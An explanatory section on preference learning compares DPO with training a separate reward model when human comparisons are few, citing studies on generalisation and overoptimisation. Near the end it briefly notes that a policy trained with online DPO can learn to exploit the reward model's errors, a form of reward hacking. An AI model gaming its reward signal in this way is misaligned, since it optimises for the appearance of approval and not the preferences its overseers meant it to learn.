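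### Is it better to skip the reward model?

DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. When there are too few comparisons to train a good reward model, the policy has to learn people's preferences from the same few comparisons. DPO treats the policy as a reward model, with an implicit reward of β log(π/π₀), where π is the current probability of a response and π₀ is its initial probability.

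The loss depends only on the difference between these rewards for the two responses in each pair. Suppose each response starts with a probability of 10%. Training could raise the preferred response to 18% and lower the other to 1.8%, or it could lower them to 5% and 0.5%. The ratio is ten to one in both cases, so the loss is the same. But in the second case, 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. With few comparisons, the data provide little evidence of whether those responses are good.

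A separate reward model can score responses the policy writes that are not in the original preference pairs, including responses to new prompts that have no human labels. These scores may be wrong, but they give the policy some feedback beyond the original pairs. DPO doesn't avoid overoptimisation either. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that policies trained with DPO and similar methods get worse as they move too far from the initial policy.

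Recent theory gives another reason to keep the reward model when comparisons are scarce. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Ruizhe Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a constructed case in which the true reward depends on only a few features. In that case, learning a reward first takes far fewer comparisons than DPO, because the reward is simple but the policy that maximises it is not. This result assumes a learning method that exploits the reward's simplicity, which ordinary reward-model training may not do. The paper also shows that, with unlimited data, either approach can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent what it needs to learn.

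*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the two kinds of reward model using the same data, loss and starting language model. The implicit reward that DPO trains generalised worse than the separate reward model, particularly when the wording of the responses changed. This is because an implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words. If people prefer a response that says "take it with food", DPO makes those words more likely, but it may not do the same for "have it at mealtimes". A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which is similar for both phrases, so one comparison can change the score of both. This advantage is larger when each preference appears in only a few comparisons.

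These disadvantages may not matter when data are plentiful. In the *RewardBench 2* experiment, DPO did about as well as PPO with most of the reward models. DPO is also simpler to run, so it is a sensible baseline. But the experiment used a large preference dataset and didn't test how either method performs as comparisons become scarce.

Online DPO keeps the reward model but avoids PPO. Peng and colleagues used it with a reward model trained on ratings of single responses, which ordinary DPO couldn't have used directly. The policy gets feedback on its current responses, but it can still learn to exploit the reward model's errors.
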